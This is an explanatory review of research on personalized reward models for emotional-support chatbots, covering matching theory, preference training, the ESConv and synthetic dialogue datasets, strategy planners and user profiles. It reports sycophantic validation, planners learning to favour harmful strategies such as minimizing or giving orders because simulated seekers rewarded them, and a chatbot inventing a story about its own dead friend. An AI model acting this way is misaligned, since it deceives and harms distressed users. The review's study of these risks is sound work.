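# Personalized reward models for emotional support and the risk of reinforcing maladaptive patterns

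## Emotional support, reward models and coping patterns: the basic ideas

A personalized reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's possible replies by how much one particular user would like them. Developers can train or steer the chatbot toward replies with high scores. Researchers have begun to apply the method to emotional support, where some people want a listener and others want advice. One clinical concern is that a chatbot optimized for a user's approval might strengthen habits that feel helpful at the time but prolong the problem, such as going over a hurt again and again or repeatedly asking for reassurance.

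Suppose two people, Ines and Tom, each have a row with a close friend who cancelled a long-planned trip and called them selfish. Both type the same account of it into a chatbot. Ines wants someone to hear how much it hurt, while Tom wants to know whether to phone first or wait. If the chatbot suggests waiting two days and then apologizing for the shouting, Ines will probably find it brisk. Several paragraphs of sympathy could leave Tom still unsure what to do.

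In this research, Ines and Tom are *seekers*, and the person or system that responds to them is the *supporter*. A *support strategy* is the kind of move a supporter makes in a turn, such as asking a question, reflecting feelings, reassuring or suggesting an action. Ines hopes for a *socio-affective response*, a reply that comforts her, shows understanding and treats her feelings as legitimate. Tom hopes for advice. A supporter could also try something neither has in mind, pointing out that the friend had just lost a job and may have spoken out of panic rather than contempt. Psychologists call this *cognitive reappraisal*, which means changing how one interprets an event to make it less distressing.

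### Matching support to the problem and to the person

The idea that good support has to fit the stressor goes back to optimal matching theory, which the psychologists Cutrona and Russell named in 1990. Its core claim, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Social Support*, is that support improves how people interpret and cope with stress only to the extent that its type matches the demands of the stressor. *Stressors Disclosed on Reddit by Caregivers of Older Adults and Social Support* describes how the theory classifies support. Action-facilitating support helps to remove the stressor, through information and advice or through goods and services. Nurturant support helps the person bear it, through empathy, expressions of esteem or a sense of belonging.

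The usual rule for matching support to a problem depends on control. If the seeker can still change the situation, the supporter should help with the problem, and otherwise with the feelings. Ines and Tom have the same problem, so this rule would give them the same kind of support. Later researchers argued that support should also match the recipient, since personality, attachment and a person's sense of control all affect what he or she needs. Personalized reward models fit this later version of the theory, but they add the assumption that a person's approval is a usable measure of what that person needs.

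Shu, Bolger and Ochsner (2021), in *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness*, tested an idea related to matching, that the right kind of help depends on the emotion. They asked 100 people in the United States to write about one current event that made them anxious and one that made them sad, and to rate from 1 to 9 how much advice and emotional support would help. For the sad events, people expected emotional support to help more (7.11) than advice (6.43). For the anxious events, they expected both to help about equally. Outsiders who read some of these accounts saw a much larger difference, rating advice more than a point higher for anxiety and emotional support more than a point higher for sadness.

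In a second study, 131 people with real troubles received a written reply from a human supporter, aimed either at changing their situation or at changing how they saw it. The expected pattern appeared in their ratings of helpfulness, but it was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the seekers' traits (anxiety, empathy and a habit of reappraising), and no single comparison survived correction for multiple tests. The fit between emotion and strategy accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in the adjusted ratings. Individual taste could explain much of the rest, which is the case for personalization, though some of it must be noise. The study is evidence on whether seekers differ in the support they prefer, and the researchers caution that a stated preference may not show what will help.

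A supporter also has to find out what a seeker wants, and some seekers say so more openly than others. *Optimal matching*, as *When support is needed* describes it, relies on a direct question when there is one and otherwise on what the seeker discloses. In the online conversations that *Eliciting and Receiving Online Support* analyzed, people got information when they asked for it outright, and got emotional support when they described events and feelings, especially negative ones. People would therefore tend to read a message like the one Ines and Tom typed as a request for comfort. Tom would do better to add a question, though a chatbot that already knew his habits would not need one.

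### From ratings to a trained chatbot

Nobody can write a formula for a good reply to someone who has just argued with a friend, so developers collect judgments of replies and train models on them, in three steps.

- A language model produces two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one. (Some systems collect a single score or a thumbs-up instead.)
- Engineers train a *reward model*, which takes in the conversation and one reply and puts out one number. They adjust it until its numbers predict the choices people made.
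- The language model that writes the replies, known as the *policy*, then produces a great many replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because strong optimization tends to turn up odd replies that score well and read badly.

The link between the numbers and the choices is normally the Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

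P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, and exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.39 higher than B, exp(−1.39) is about 0.25 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so the model predicts that people choose A four times in five. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 5 and 3.61 give the same prediction as scores of 1.39 and 0. In training, the usual penalty for each recorded choice is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the reply the person chose. In the example above, the penalty is 0.22 if the person chose A and 1.61 if the person chose B, so a confident wrong prediction leads to a large correction.

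The procedure uses only a person's choice of reply, usually made on the spot, and doesn't check how that person is doing a week later. The replies people approve of aren't always the ones that help them. One reason is *sycophancy*, agreement or validation when the situation called for correction, qualification or challenge.

### What personalization adds

An ordinary reward model has one scale for everybody, so it pools the preferences of people like Ines and Tom. Suppose people like Ines choose the listening reply over the advice 80% of the time, and people like Tom choose it 20% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the pooled rate is 50% and the best-fitting difference in reward is zero, so the model scores both replies equally, although nearly everyone in the data has a clear preference. With three people like Ines for every one like Tom, the pooled rate is 65%, the difference is about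 0.62 in favour of listening, and training pushes the policy to console Tom too.

A *personalized reward model* scores the same reply differently for different users. The difference between two replies' scores can then be +1.39 for Ines and −1.39 for Tom, so each gets the reply they would have picked. To do this, the system needs a *user representation*, which is whatever it holds about one user, in the form of a learned vector of numbers, a written profile, stored memories or a list of past choices. Much of this material records *revealed preference*, which is inferred from what people choose, rate highly or come back to, rather than from what they say they want on reflection.

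Training with a user-specific reward is one way to fit a chatbot to its user. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and put a profile or memories in its prompt, the text it receives before replying. If the prompt includes a note that Ines dislikes being told what to do, the replies will probably change, even though no reward model has scored replies for her. Many products also offer settings where users can pick a warmer or blunter style from a menu.

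The routes differ in how a user's approval affects the replies. A system with a user-specific reward optimizes for approval, so training will produce more of whatever Ines tends to reward, whether or not it is good for her. With a profile or memory, the effect depends on how a policy trained on the general public responds to facts about her, and those facts may have nothing to do with approval. A setting is closer to a considered choice, because Ines makes it deliberately and can see and undo it, though it can become outdated if she forgets about it. A single product may combine all three, but experiments typically isolate one. An experiment in which stored memories make a chatbot more agreeable does not show that a trained personal reward would do the same, or to the same degree.

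### Four patterns of coping

Coping is maladaptive, roughly, when it eases distress now but prolongs or worsens the underlying problem. Four patterns matter for chatbots, and each has an ordinary form that is no cause for concern.

*Rumination* means dwelling repeatedly on distress and its causes without moving toward a solution. In the third week after the quarrel, Ines is still replaying the phone call every night and asking why her friend thinks so little of her. Most people work out what happened in a quarrel by going over it on the first night or the first few. This becomes maladaptive when going over it again brings no new understanding or decision and the person's mood sinks each time. *Co-rumination* is rumination by two parties together, one of which can be a chatbot.

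*Avoidance* means escaping a feared situation or feeling, which brings relief now but leaves the fear intact. Tom mutes his friend and spends his evenings polishing a message he never sends. It is sensible to wait a day to cool off, or to stay away for good from someone who really is dangerous. Avoidance becomes a problem when each evening of relief makes the next attempt to write harder, and Tom never learns that his friend would have been glad to hear from him.

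*Reassurance seeking* means repeatedly asking others to confirm that all is well, with relief that soon fades. For example, Ines asks whether she is selfish, feels better for an hour, and then asks again in slightly different words. Most people ask a question like this once, to someone in a position to know, and accept the answer. Asking becomes maladaptive when no answer is enough and the person handles every doubt by seeking reassurance.

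*Dependence* is reliance on the system that the user finds hard to reduce, or that displaces relationships or other ways of coping. Tom, for example, can no longer answer a friend's message without consulting the chatbot first, and he has stopped talking to his sister about such messages. Heavy use alone doesn't show dependence, since a person may talk to a chatbot every day, still see friends and be able to stop without much difficulty.

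In each case, the ordinary form differs from the maladaptive one in what happens over repeated occasions. The same comforting reply could be right for Ines on the first night and wrong on the twentieth, and she might rate it equally highly both times. A reward model fitted to ratings of single replies can't distinguish the two nights. Developers could supply the history as an input, but it won't change the score if her ratings are just as high on the twentieth night.

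A personalized reward would harm Ines in this way only if she prefers replies that prolong her rumination, the system picks up that preference, training turns it into more such replies, and those replies leave her coping worse over weeks or months. Researchers have studied parts of this sequence separately, some with real users and some with simulated ones. No published study appears to follow it from a personalized reward through to a user's long-term coping.

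### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half (49%) use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Of those users, 20% ever turn to one "for emotional support or advice", or 10% of all adults. Fewer use chatbots for companionship (8% of users and 4% of adults), while 42% of adults use them to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. Use for emotional support falls with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those 50 to 64 and 2% of those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). A RAND Corporation survey reported by The Washington Times (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 have sought help from a chatbot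 when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year before.

Other estimates vary widely, mostly because they count different things. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, by Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, collects several. Stade and colleagues found that 24% of a US adult sample had used language models for mental health support, and Rousmaniere and colleagues found nearly 49% among people with an ongoing psychological condition. Counts of conversations give much smaller figures than counts of people. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. In their own survey of Belgian psychology students, Bernaerts and colleagues found that about 40% had used chatbots for mental health support, but more than two thirds of those did so only rarely and none did so daily.

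"Ever use" is thus very different from regular use, and even more different from dependence. These figures are about real people, but they show only how many might be exposed to a problem. They don't show whose chatbot had adapted to its user or by which route. They may also miss some use. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support from general chatbots often starts by accident in the middle of a task. Someone who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague may well answer "no" to Pew's question.

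## Dialogue datasets labeled with support strategies

To train a chatbot to choose between listening and advising, developers need conversations labeled with the support strategy behind each message and how the seeker received it. Most of this research builds on ESConv (Emotional Support Conversation), a dataset that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) presented in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. The review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) counted 330 citations of it by June 2025. The seekers were real people who were paid to take part. The dataset shows what researchers have been able to record about the support people like, which is the first step in tracing how those preferences affect coping.

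### Collecting ESConv

Liu and colleagues had crowd workers chat in pairs, one as seeker and one as supporter. Applicants for the supporter role first took an eleven-part tutorial, with a conversation excerpt and a quiz question in each part. Only 425 of 5,449 passed. Before each chat, the seeker picked one of five problems, such as a breakup or a job crisis, and one of seven emotions, rated the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5, and described the situation. The supporter did not know these details at the start. The problem was current in three quarters of the conversations and from the seeker's past in the rest.

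The tutorial taught supporters to structure a conversation in three stages, adapted from the psychologist Clara Hill's Helping Skills Theory. In *exploration*, the supporter finds out what the problem is; in *comforting*, they show empathy and understanding; and in *action*, they help the seeker decide what to do. Supporters could move back and forth as needed. Hill's middle stage is *insight*, in which the helper leads the person to a new understanding of themselves. Liu and colleagues replaced it with comforting because reinterpreting someone's feelings and behaviour is difficult, and risky for inexperienced supporters. They also left out a skill Hill calls *challenging*, which means pointing out a contradiction or an irrational belief.

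That was a sensible precaution with crowd workers, but it affects everything built on ESConv. The dataset has no separate label for cognitive reappraisal or for the kind of disagreement missing from sycophantic replies, and a model that learns its strategies from the dataset learns from supporters who weren't trained in either.

Before writing each message, the supporter chose one of eight labels for it. The examples below are invented replies to Ines about her quarrel. The last column gives each label's share of the 14,855 supporter messages in the first release.

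| Label | What the supporter does | Example | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Asks for information that helps the seeker spell out the problem | "What happened just before your friend said that?" | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Repeats the seeker's account more briefly | "So the trip is off, and you got the blame for minding." | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | Describes what the seeker seems to feel | "You sound more hurt than angry." | 7.8% |
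| Self-disclosure | Mentions a similar experience or emotion | "I fell out with my oldest friend once, and I felt awful for days." | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to the seeker's strengths and encourages them | "You've been a loyal friend, and you'll get through this." | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a way to change things, without giving orders | "Maybe you could write once you've both slept on it." | 15.6% |
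| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources, or answers a question | "There are free listening lines you can call at night." | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries or does anything else | "Hello, I'm glad you wrote." | 18.1% |

### One conversation, label by label

Suppose Tom is the seeker. In the survey he picks "problems with friends" and anger, and rates the anger at 4. He opens by describing the quarrel. The supporter selects the *question* strategy and asks what Tom and his friend had been talking about just before it. Tom answers that he had been complaining about the price of the hotel.

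The supporter now sends two messages in a row. For one they select *reflection of feelings* and write that Tom sounds hurt as well as angry. For the other they select *self-disclosure* and mention an argument they once had with a flatmate over money. Each time Tom has received at least two new messages, the chat platform asks whether they help him feel better, and he answers with one to five stars. He gives these two messages four stars.

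Tom says he can't decide whether to phone. The supporter selects *affirmation and reassurance* and tells him that an old friendship can survive one bad call. The supporter then selects *providing suggestions* and asks whether he has thought of sending a short message first. Tom gives five stars. In the survey after the chat, he rates his anger at 2 and also rates how well the supporter understood him and stayed on topic.

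The supporter's last message is grammatically a question, but its label is *providing suggestions* because the label records the supporter's intent. Tom's five-star rating covers both a reassurance and a suggestion. He may have liked only one of them, so the rating doesn't show whether he prefers comfort or advice.

### What the researchers kept

Liu and colleagues started with 2,472 conversations and dropped those that the seeker had not finished or that had fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. They then filtered these automatically by message length and survey answers, favouring conversations in which the seeker's distress had fallen by at least a point and the seeker had found the supporter understanding and relevant. This left 1,053 conversations, which averaged about 30 messages and 23 minutes. Agreement between the filter and three human reviewers about which conversations were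 good was moderate (average kappa 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Newly trained supporters also reviewed 2,545 of the strategy labels, and the researchers changed 139.

A second round of collection brought the total to the 1,300 conversations that most later papers use. According to the dataset's documentation, CoAI Group's *Emotional-Support-Conversation* (2021), 95 of them concern new topics such as sleep problems and procrastination.

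In the original 1,053 conversations, seekers' average distress fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it, and 80% of their 6,213 star ratings were fours or fives. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the training worked. It may well have, but part of the improvement comes from selection, because their check also removed conversations that had gone badly. Only 4% of the ratings are ones or twos, so a reward model has few examples of what seekers dislike.

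### Datasets written by language models

Because crowdsourcing is expensive and real counselling transcripts are confidential, researchers have built most later datasets with language models. *EmoTrace* (2026) notes this and gives the example of CPsyCounD, which has 3,134 dialogues generated from counselling reports. For AugESC, researchers trained a mid-sized model on ESConv and had it expand short descriptions of situations into 65,000 dialogues. ExTES has 11,177 dialogues, which ChatGPT generated from definitions of the strategies and an example from ESConv. ServeForEmo, which *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes, has about 3,700 dialogues, generated by three model roles: one plays the seeker, another picks the strategy, and the third writes the reply.

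In these dialogues nobody is in distress. The seeker is simulated, so any relief it expresses is part of the text the model produced.

In *SocialSim*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to make simulated seekers more like particular people. They took real questions from a dataset of Chinese mental health forum posts, removed those about suicide and other sensitive topics, and had GPT-4 turn each question into a persona with an age, occupation, personality, problem, earlier attempts to solve it, and goals for the conversation. GPT-4 could make reasonable guesses about attributes the post didn't mention, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. GPT-4 then wrote one dialogue for each of the 3,229 personas, reasoning about the seeker's situation, thoughts and likely actions before choosing a strategy. Of the persona's attributes, the goals are the closest to a preference about support,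 but GPT-4 may have guessed some of them, and no real seeker rated the replies.

Chen and colleagues asked 30 workers to score 30 dialogues from each of several datasets on a scale from 0 to 3. Their own dialogues averaged 2.79 for helpfulness, against 2.50 for ExTES, 2.16 for ESConv and 1.46 for AugESC. The raters also found GPT-4's dialogues more human-like than those written by humans, 2.57 to 2.25. Crowd workers type fast and make mistakes, so "human-like" here may mean something closer to "well written". The researchers also trained copies of one language model on the different datasets and had people chat with them. In 72 comparisons, these real participants reported an immediate preference for the model trained on the persona dialogues 65 times and for the one trained on ESConv twice.

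A dataset can score well on such checks and still be a poor record of how support works. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang et al., 2026) compares ESConv with eight synthetic datasets, not including SocialSim, using a language model to estimate the seeker's distress at each turn. The synthetic supporters used a narrower range of strategies. In ESConv, no strategy accounts for more than 24% of turns, while in one synthetic dataset suggestions alone make up 49%. Self-disclosure accounts for 12% of turns in ESConv and is almost absent from the synthetic data.

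Gong and colleagues also asked how much the seeker's next state depends on what the supporter just did. They measured it as

I(S; D′ | D)

where S is the supporter's strategy, D is the seeker's current distress (low, medium or high) and D′ is the distress in the seeker's next message. The formula gives the extra information, in bits, that the strategy provides about D′ once D is known. Some of that can be spurious. If a script has the supporter move on to advice just as the seeker starts to recover, the two will go together even though neither is responding to the other. So the researchers shuffled the strategies among moments with the same current distress in the same fifth of a conversation, and subtracted the average value that the shuffled data gave.

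The remainder was 0.039 bits in ESConv and 0.007 in a set of GPT-4o dialogues. New instructions meant to narrow this gap raised the GPT-4o figure only to 0.013, although instructions about *when* the seeker should recover worked fairly well. A model trained on dialogues like these could learn that people feel better towards the end of a chat without learning which replies helped.

### Data from people's own posts

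*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) draws on 11,066 support dialogues from real seekers on Reddit. It deliberately keeps informal and aggressive messages because earlier simulated seekers had been articulate and cooperative. The paper uses the dialogues to build a better simulated seeker, so chatbots evaluated with this method are still tested on simulated conversations.

The dataset in *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) includes each seeker's history, which ESConv lacks. It pairs each of 798 Reddit posts with at least two posts the same seeker wrote in the preceding year. The system summarizes this history before it writes a reply, and the summary is meant to include patterns that keep a problem going. Given Ines's posts from the past three weeks, such a system might detect that she keeps returning to the same phone call. Five evaluators with graduate training in psychology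 rated the replies. Fifty seekers also rated replies to their own posts and liked this system best, but they rated single replies on the spot. The histories contain what people wrote about their lives but don't record which support they found useful.

### Several strategies in one turn

Tom's supporter twice used two strategies before he answered. ESConv allowed this by letting supporters send several messages in a row, each with its own label. But most systems trained on it learned to predict one label and one message at a time. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* that this mixes up two tasks, replying to the seeker and continuing one's own message. They found that 2,525 of 13,767 supporter turns used more than one strategy, and one turn used seven. They proposed that a model should predict the whole turn as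 a sequence of strategies, each with its own text.

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, built on this. (They count turns a little differently and find several strategies in 17.7% of them.) One of their methods writes the whole turn in a single pass. The other adds a strategy and its text, decides whether to stop, and goes on to at most three. They trained both with a reward for matching the strategies the human supporter had used:

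reward = 1 − (edits needed) / (length of the longer sequence)

An edit adds, removes or replaces one strategy. If the supporter gave Tom a reassurance and then a suggestion, and the model predicts only the suggestion, one edit corrects the prediction and the reward is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The stepwise method also gives a point for stopping at the right time, and badly formatted output gets no reward. Tom's five-star rating does not affect the reward.

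The best version reproduced the supporter's exact sequence in 33.5% of test turns, compared with 25.2% for a model limited to one strategy. On turns that really had several, it managed 13.4%, where the limited model could get none. GPT-5, without this training, matched less than 1% overall. That doesn't make GPT-5 a bad supporter. In the evaluation by Bai and colleagues, large language models also matched the recorded strategies poorly, yet their overall performance came out ahead of the human supporters'. There are usually several reasonable ways to answer someone like Tom, and the dataset contains the one that a particular crowd worker chose. (Language models also have favourite strategies of their own.)

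### What the labels can support as evidence

The labels are good evidence of what briefly trained supporters do, and in what order. They also help to build chatbots that people prefer. Liu and colleagues had crowd workers compare a small chatbot that chose its strategies based on the conversation with one that picked them at random, in the same overall proportions. Workers preferred the chosen strategies in 56 of 100 comparisons and the random ones in 36. This experiment tests whether the choice of strategy matters, but its outcome was which chatbot people liked. Workers also judged which chatbot comforted better, and that difference (47 to 39) was not statistically significant.

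Supporters in ESConv chose their strategies for a reason rather than at random, and we don't know how a seeker would have responded to a different reply at the same moment. Timing also makes simple comparisons between strategies misleading. Average ratings rose from 4.03 in the first third of a conversation to 4.44 in the last, and suggestions tend to come late, so they would be rated higher than questions even if the two were equally helpful. Gong and colleagues found that the seeker's estimated distress fell after 48% of suggestions and 30% of questions, but timing affects these figures too. Overall, the strategy label explained only 1.9% of the variation in how distress changed from one seeker message to the next.

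One could conclude from that 1.9% that the choice of strategy hardly matters, but a small average effect is also what one would expect if advice calms people like Tom and upsets people like Ines. (The distress scores come from a language model reading the messages, which adds noise, and some seekers write "thanks, that helps" out of politeness.)

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need many conversations with each person. ESConv had 532 seekers for its original 1,053 conversations, or about two conversations and twelve star ratings each. Even those may be hard to link to the same person. Alubeto's version of the dataset, formatted for the conversation-analysis toolkit ConvoKit, lists 2,600 speakers for 1,300 conversations, which suggests that everyone is counted as a new person in every chat. Later researchers have reanalyzed the ratings by group of user, but this does not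 provide a record of one person's preferences.

ESConv also includes no follow-up after the chats, so it is unknown whether the seekers had phoned the friend a week later or whether their relief had lasted. If Ines had asked one supporter for reassurance on Monday and another on Tuesday, and felt better for an hour each time, ESConv would record both conversations as successful.

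## Choosing a strategy for a particular user

A chatbot that chooses its support strategies explicitly works in two steps. First a planner, often a small separate model, takes in the conversation so far and whatever the system holds about the user, and gives each strategy a probability. The system picks a strategy on that basis, and the language model then writes a reply that carries it out. The first step is a function

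π(a | s, u)

which gives the probability of strategy a for the dialogue s and the user representation u.

Suppose Ines and Tom have both just sent their account of the quarrel. A planner that ignores u has to treat them alike, and might assign a 40% probability to asking a question, 30% to reflecting feelings, 20% to making a suggestion and 10% to everything else. A note that Tom usually wants advice could raise the probability of a suggestion to 60% for him and leave Ines's figures unchanged. Most general-purpose chatbots have no separate planner and choose a strategy as they write, which makes it harder to tell a bad strategy from a good one carried out badly.

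### Copying supporters or planning ahead

The simplest way to train a planner is to have it predict the strategy that the human supporter chose at the same point in an ESConv conversation. The planner then learns what supporters tended to do next, which isn't always what helped.

Other planners estimate what each strategy would lead to. *EmoTrace* lists several, including MultiESC (2022), which chose strategies by estimating the seeker's later feedback, and straQ*, which learned a long-run value for each strategy. A recent and elaborate example is AFlow, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*. Three language models play a seeker, a supporter and a judge. From some point in a conversation, the program tries a strategy, generates the supporter's reply and the seeker's answer, and simulates up to three further steps.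 The judge scores each reply from 0 to 5 for empathy (E), quality of information (I), naturalness (H) and strategic efficacy (S), and the program combines the scores:

r = (0.1E + 0.1I + 0.1H + 0.2S) / 2.5

A reply with scores of 4, 3, 4 and 5 gets 2.1/2.5, or 0.84. The program averages these results over the simulated continuation and uses the average as the value of trying that strategy at that point. It repeats this many times, mostly with strategies that have done well so far but sometimes with the others.

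Training then turns these values into probabilities. Each point in the search gets a "flow", the value from the search multiplied by a second, learned estimate. The flow after a strategy should equal the flow before it times the probability of choosing that strategy. So if asking Tom a question leads to twice as much flow as reassuring him, the planner should ask twice as often. Zou and colleagues apply the same condition to longer stretches of conversation, so a good result late in the chat can raise the probability of the choices that led to it.

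On the ESConv test set, AFlow chose the same strategy as the human supporter 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.2% for Claude 3.5 and 58.4% for GPT-4o. Agreement with supporters is an odd measure for a method meant to improve on copying them. AFlow also looks only a few exchanges ahead, with a simulated seeker. Its planner uses only the dialogue, with no representation of the user. Its judge applies the same scale to everyone, whereas some later reward models score replies against a persona.

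### Strategies that models overuse

Language models tend to favour some strategies whatever the user needs. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of this "preference bias" in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace the bias to gaps in the model's knowledge of how to choose strategies. They train the model with a reward for both accuracy and confidence, adjusted according to whether the case falls within the model's knowledge.

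Planners weigh alternative strategies, but they do not always reduce the bias. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four planners on three tasks, including emotional support. It used the measure from Kang and colleagues, which compares the strategies a planner selects with those that suit the context. Higher scores mean more bias. With Llama 3 70B in the emotional support task, simply prompting the model to choose a strategy scored 1.54. The two planners that relied on reinforcement learning scored 1.95 and 2.16, while the two that searched through possible continuations at the time of the reply scored 1.42 and 1.38. The other two language models showed the same pattern. The abstract correctly describes all the planners as biased, but in emotional support the search planners were slightly less biased than plain prompting.

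To find where the bias came from, Huang and colleagues swapped the language models that played the supporter, the user and the judge, and measured how similar the resulting choices of strategy were (1 means identical). In emotional support, changing the user model lowered the similarity to between 0.1 and 0.3, while changing the supporter model typically left it between 0.5 and 0.7. The paper's figures suggest that changing the judge had a small effect in emotional support, but its explanation suggests a large one. Even so, a planner trained this way depends heavily on which language model played the person in distress. For example, if that model responds positively to every suggestion, the planner will learn to make suggestions.

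An obvious remedy is to simulate many different people. When Huang and colleagues gave the simulated users Big Five personality profiles and decision-making styles, the bias score rose in all 36 combinations of planner, language model and task. They conclude that personas often make the bias worse, perhaps because a simulated user with a stated personality reacts in a stereotyped way that a planner can exploit. But the differences aren't statistically significant, according to the caption of their table, so the safer reading is that personas didn't help.

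One experiment also added four bad strategies to the emotional support task: minimizing the problem, interrupting, confronting and giving orders. Over ten rounds of training, planners chose these strategies more and more often, and their measured success tended to rise because the simulated seekers reported feeling better. Real seekers would probably react differently to being told that their problem is small. Still, the experiment shows that, with simulated users, training can make harmful replies more common when the reward depends on how a person seems to feel by the end of the chat.

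### Bringing in the user

A system can learn about a user from a questionnaire, the conversation itself or older writing. Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, use the conversation. They first train a model on ESConv. The model then replies to messages from synthetic dialogues, summarizes the user's likely profile and emotional state, and revises its reply using the summary. The original and revised replies form a training pair, with the revision marked as better.

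They train on these pairs with *direct preference optimization*, which does without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but a reply's score is

β × ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the model before training)

with β set to 0.1. A reply that has become ten times as likely scores about 0.23. Training raises the score of the revision relative to the original, and after two rounds the model is supposed to write the revised kind of reply straight away.

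The "user preference" in the paper's subtitle is the model's guess about what an imagined person would like, since no seeker chose between the replies in these pairs. The method assumes that revising a reply based on this guess improves it. Fifty undergraduates chatted with the different versions and rated the later ones higher on engagement, among other things, which supports the assumption for immediate ratings. But in the paper's example of a better reply, the chatbot tells a grieving user about its own childhood friend who died in a car accident. This is more specific than "I'm sorry to hear that", but the story is invented. Users also have no profile to inspect, because the finished model no longer writes the summary.

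MindTailor, the system that Han and colleagues built around people's old Reddit posts, writes an explicit summary of the person. It retrieves the earlier posts closest in meaning to the new one and writes a case formulation, the kind of structured account that therapists use. This covers the person's strengths and values, the underlying concern, the history that keeps it going, and a plan for the reply. Three simulated counsellors then criticize a draft of the reply. The first looks for thoughts that the person could see differently, which brings in cognitive reappraisal, a strategy that has no label in ESConv. The second looks for acceptance and the third for practical steps. The system acts on at most two of their points at a time, because trying to satisfy every criticism made the replies worse.

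LLM judges preferred MindTailor's replies to those of the same model prompted directly with the post history in 53% to 98% of comparisons, depending on the models. Both had the history, so the difference reflects the formulation and the criticism and doesn't show how much the history contributes.

### Empathy without tailoring

*EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether support fits the person who gets it. It has 100 user profiles, expanded from real questionnaires with language models, and each includes a personality, a problem, a goal and a way of speaking. To simulate a user, one component tracks the user's private thoughts and feelings after each reply and another writes the user's next message. A third grades the conversation from the user's point of view on ten dimensions, including empathy, whether the reply was appropriate for this user, whether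 the strategy adapted, and whether the problem came closer to a solution.

The researchers tested 20 language models this way and concluded that they were good at empathy but consistently failed to tailor their support. Their opening example is a remark like "Don't be too hard on yourself" after a failed presentation. A resilient person may find it encouraging, while a perfectionist may take it to mean that the mistake didn't matter. A judge who sees only the text would probably approve of it in both cases.

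The benchmark relies on simulated users, so its automatic judges were also checked against real people. Fifty participants talked to five of the models about their own problems and rated the 183 conversations. The judge used in the benchmark matched their ratings of adaptive strategy better when it was given more information about the user: the correlation was 0.22 from the text alone, 0.40 with the user's profile, and 0.46 with the user's inner state as well. But a correlation of 0.46 leaves about four fifths of the variation in the ratings unexplained, and agreement was better for mood improvement (0.61) than for either of the two dimensions concerned with fit. The finding that models fail to tailor their strategies to the user is plausible, though it rests on the part of the benchmark that is harder to validate.

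### One person, different wishes

A profile is useful for choosing a strategy only as long as it stays accurate. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) followed 19 real users of a companion called PAIR for 14 days and 1,093 sessions. All were adults in the United States aged 18 to 33, and none were in psychological or psychiatric treatment. PAIR interviewed each user at the start about things like coping habits and sources of support, and updated its memory every evening. It chose between four broad strategies (changing the situation, shifting attention, seeing the event differently and calming the reaction), mainly according to how intense the emotion was and how much control the person had. It then asked questions, offered comfort and finally made a suggestion.

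What participants wanted changed over the two weeks and from one moment to the next. One man wanted empathy at first but came to prefer practical suggestions. One woman sometimes wanted the companion to "push me a little", and another participant sometimes only needed to hear that things would be all right. One participant found solutions overwhelming when she still wanted to talk, and another preferred the earlier part of the conversations to the advice that followed. PAIR's design pushed every conversation toward action within about ten turns, whether or not the person was ready.

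PAIR also misjudged how strongly people felt. Its estimates of a feeling's pleasantness correlated well with participants' own ratings (0.67), but its estimates of arousal, or how activated they felt, did not (0.24). One participant said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Because PAIR chose a strategy partly by intensity, an error like this could lead to the wrong kind of help even with a perfect profile.

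One participant felt that PAIR relied too heavily on stored answers from the first interview and treated occasional activities as daily habits. A fixed profile preserves such answers even when they are old. Nine participants said that their corrections didn't last, or that they had given up making them. A model that keeps rewriting its memory can lose new information.

Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), in *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, also argue that a system should keep updating a user's preferred style instead of storing it as a fixed attribute. They had 51 people choose between neutral, moderately emotional and deeply emotional replies in 12 everyday scenarios. The preferred intensity varied with the scenario, though no two scenarios differed reliably after correction for multiple tests. However, participants were reacting to written scenarios, and the personal characteristic they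 tested was gender, so the study doesn't rule out stable individual tastes.

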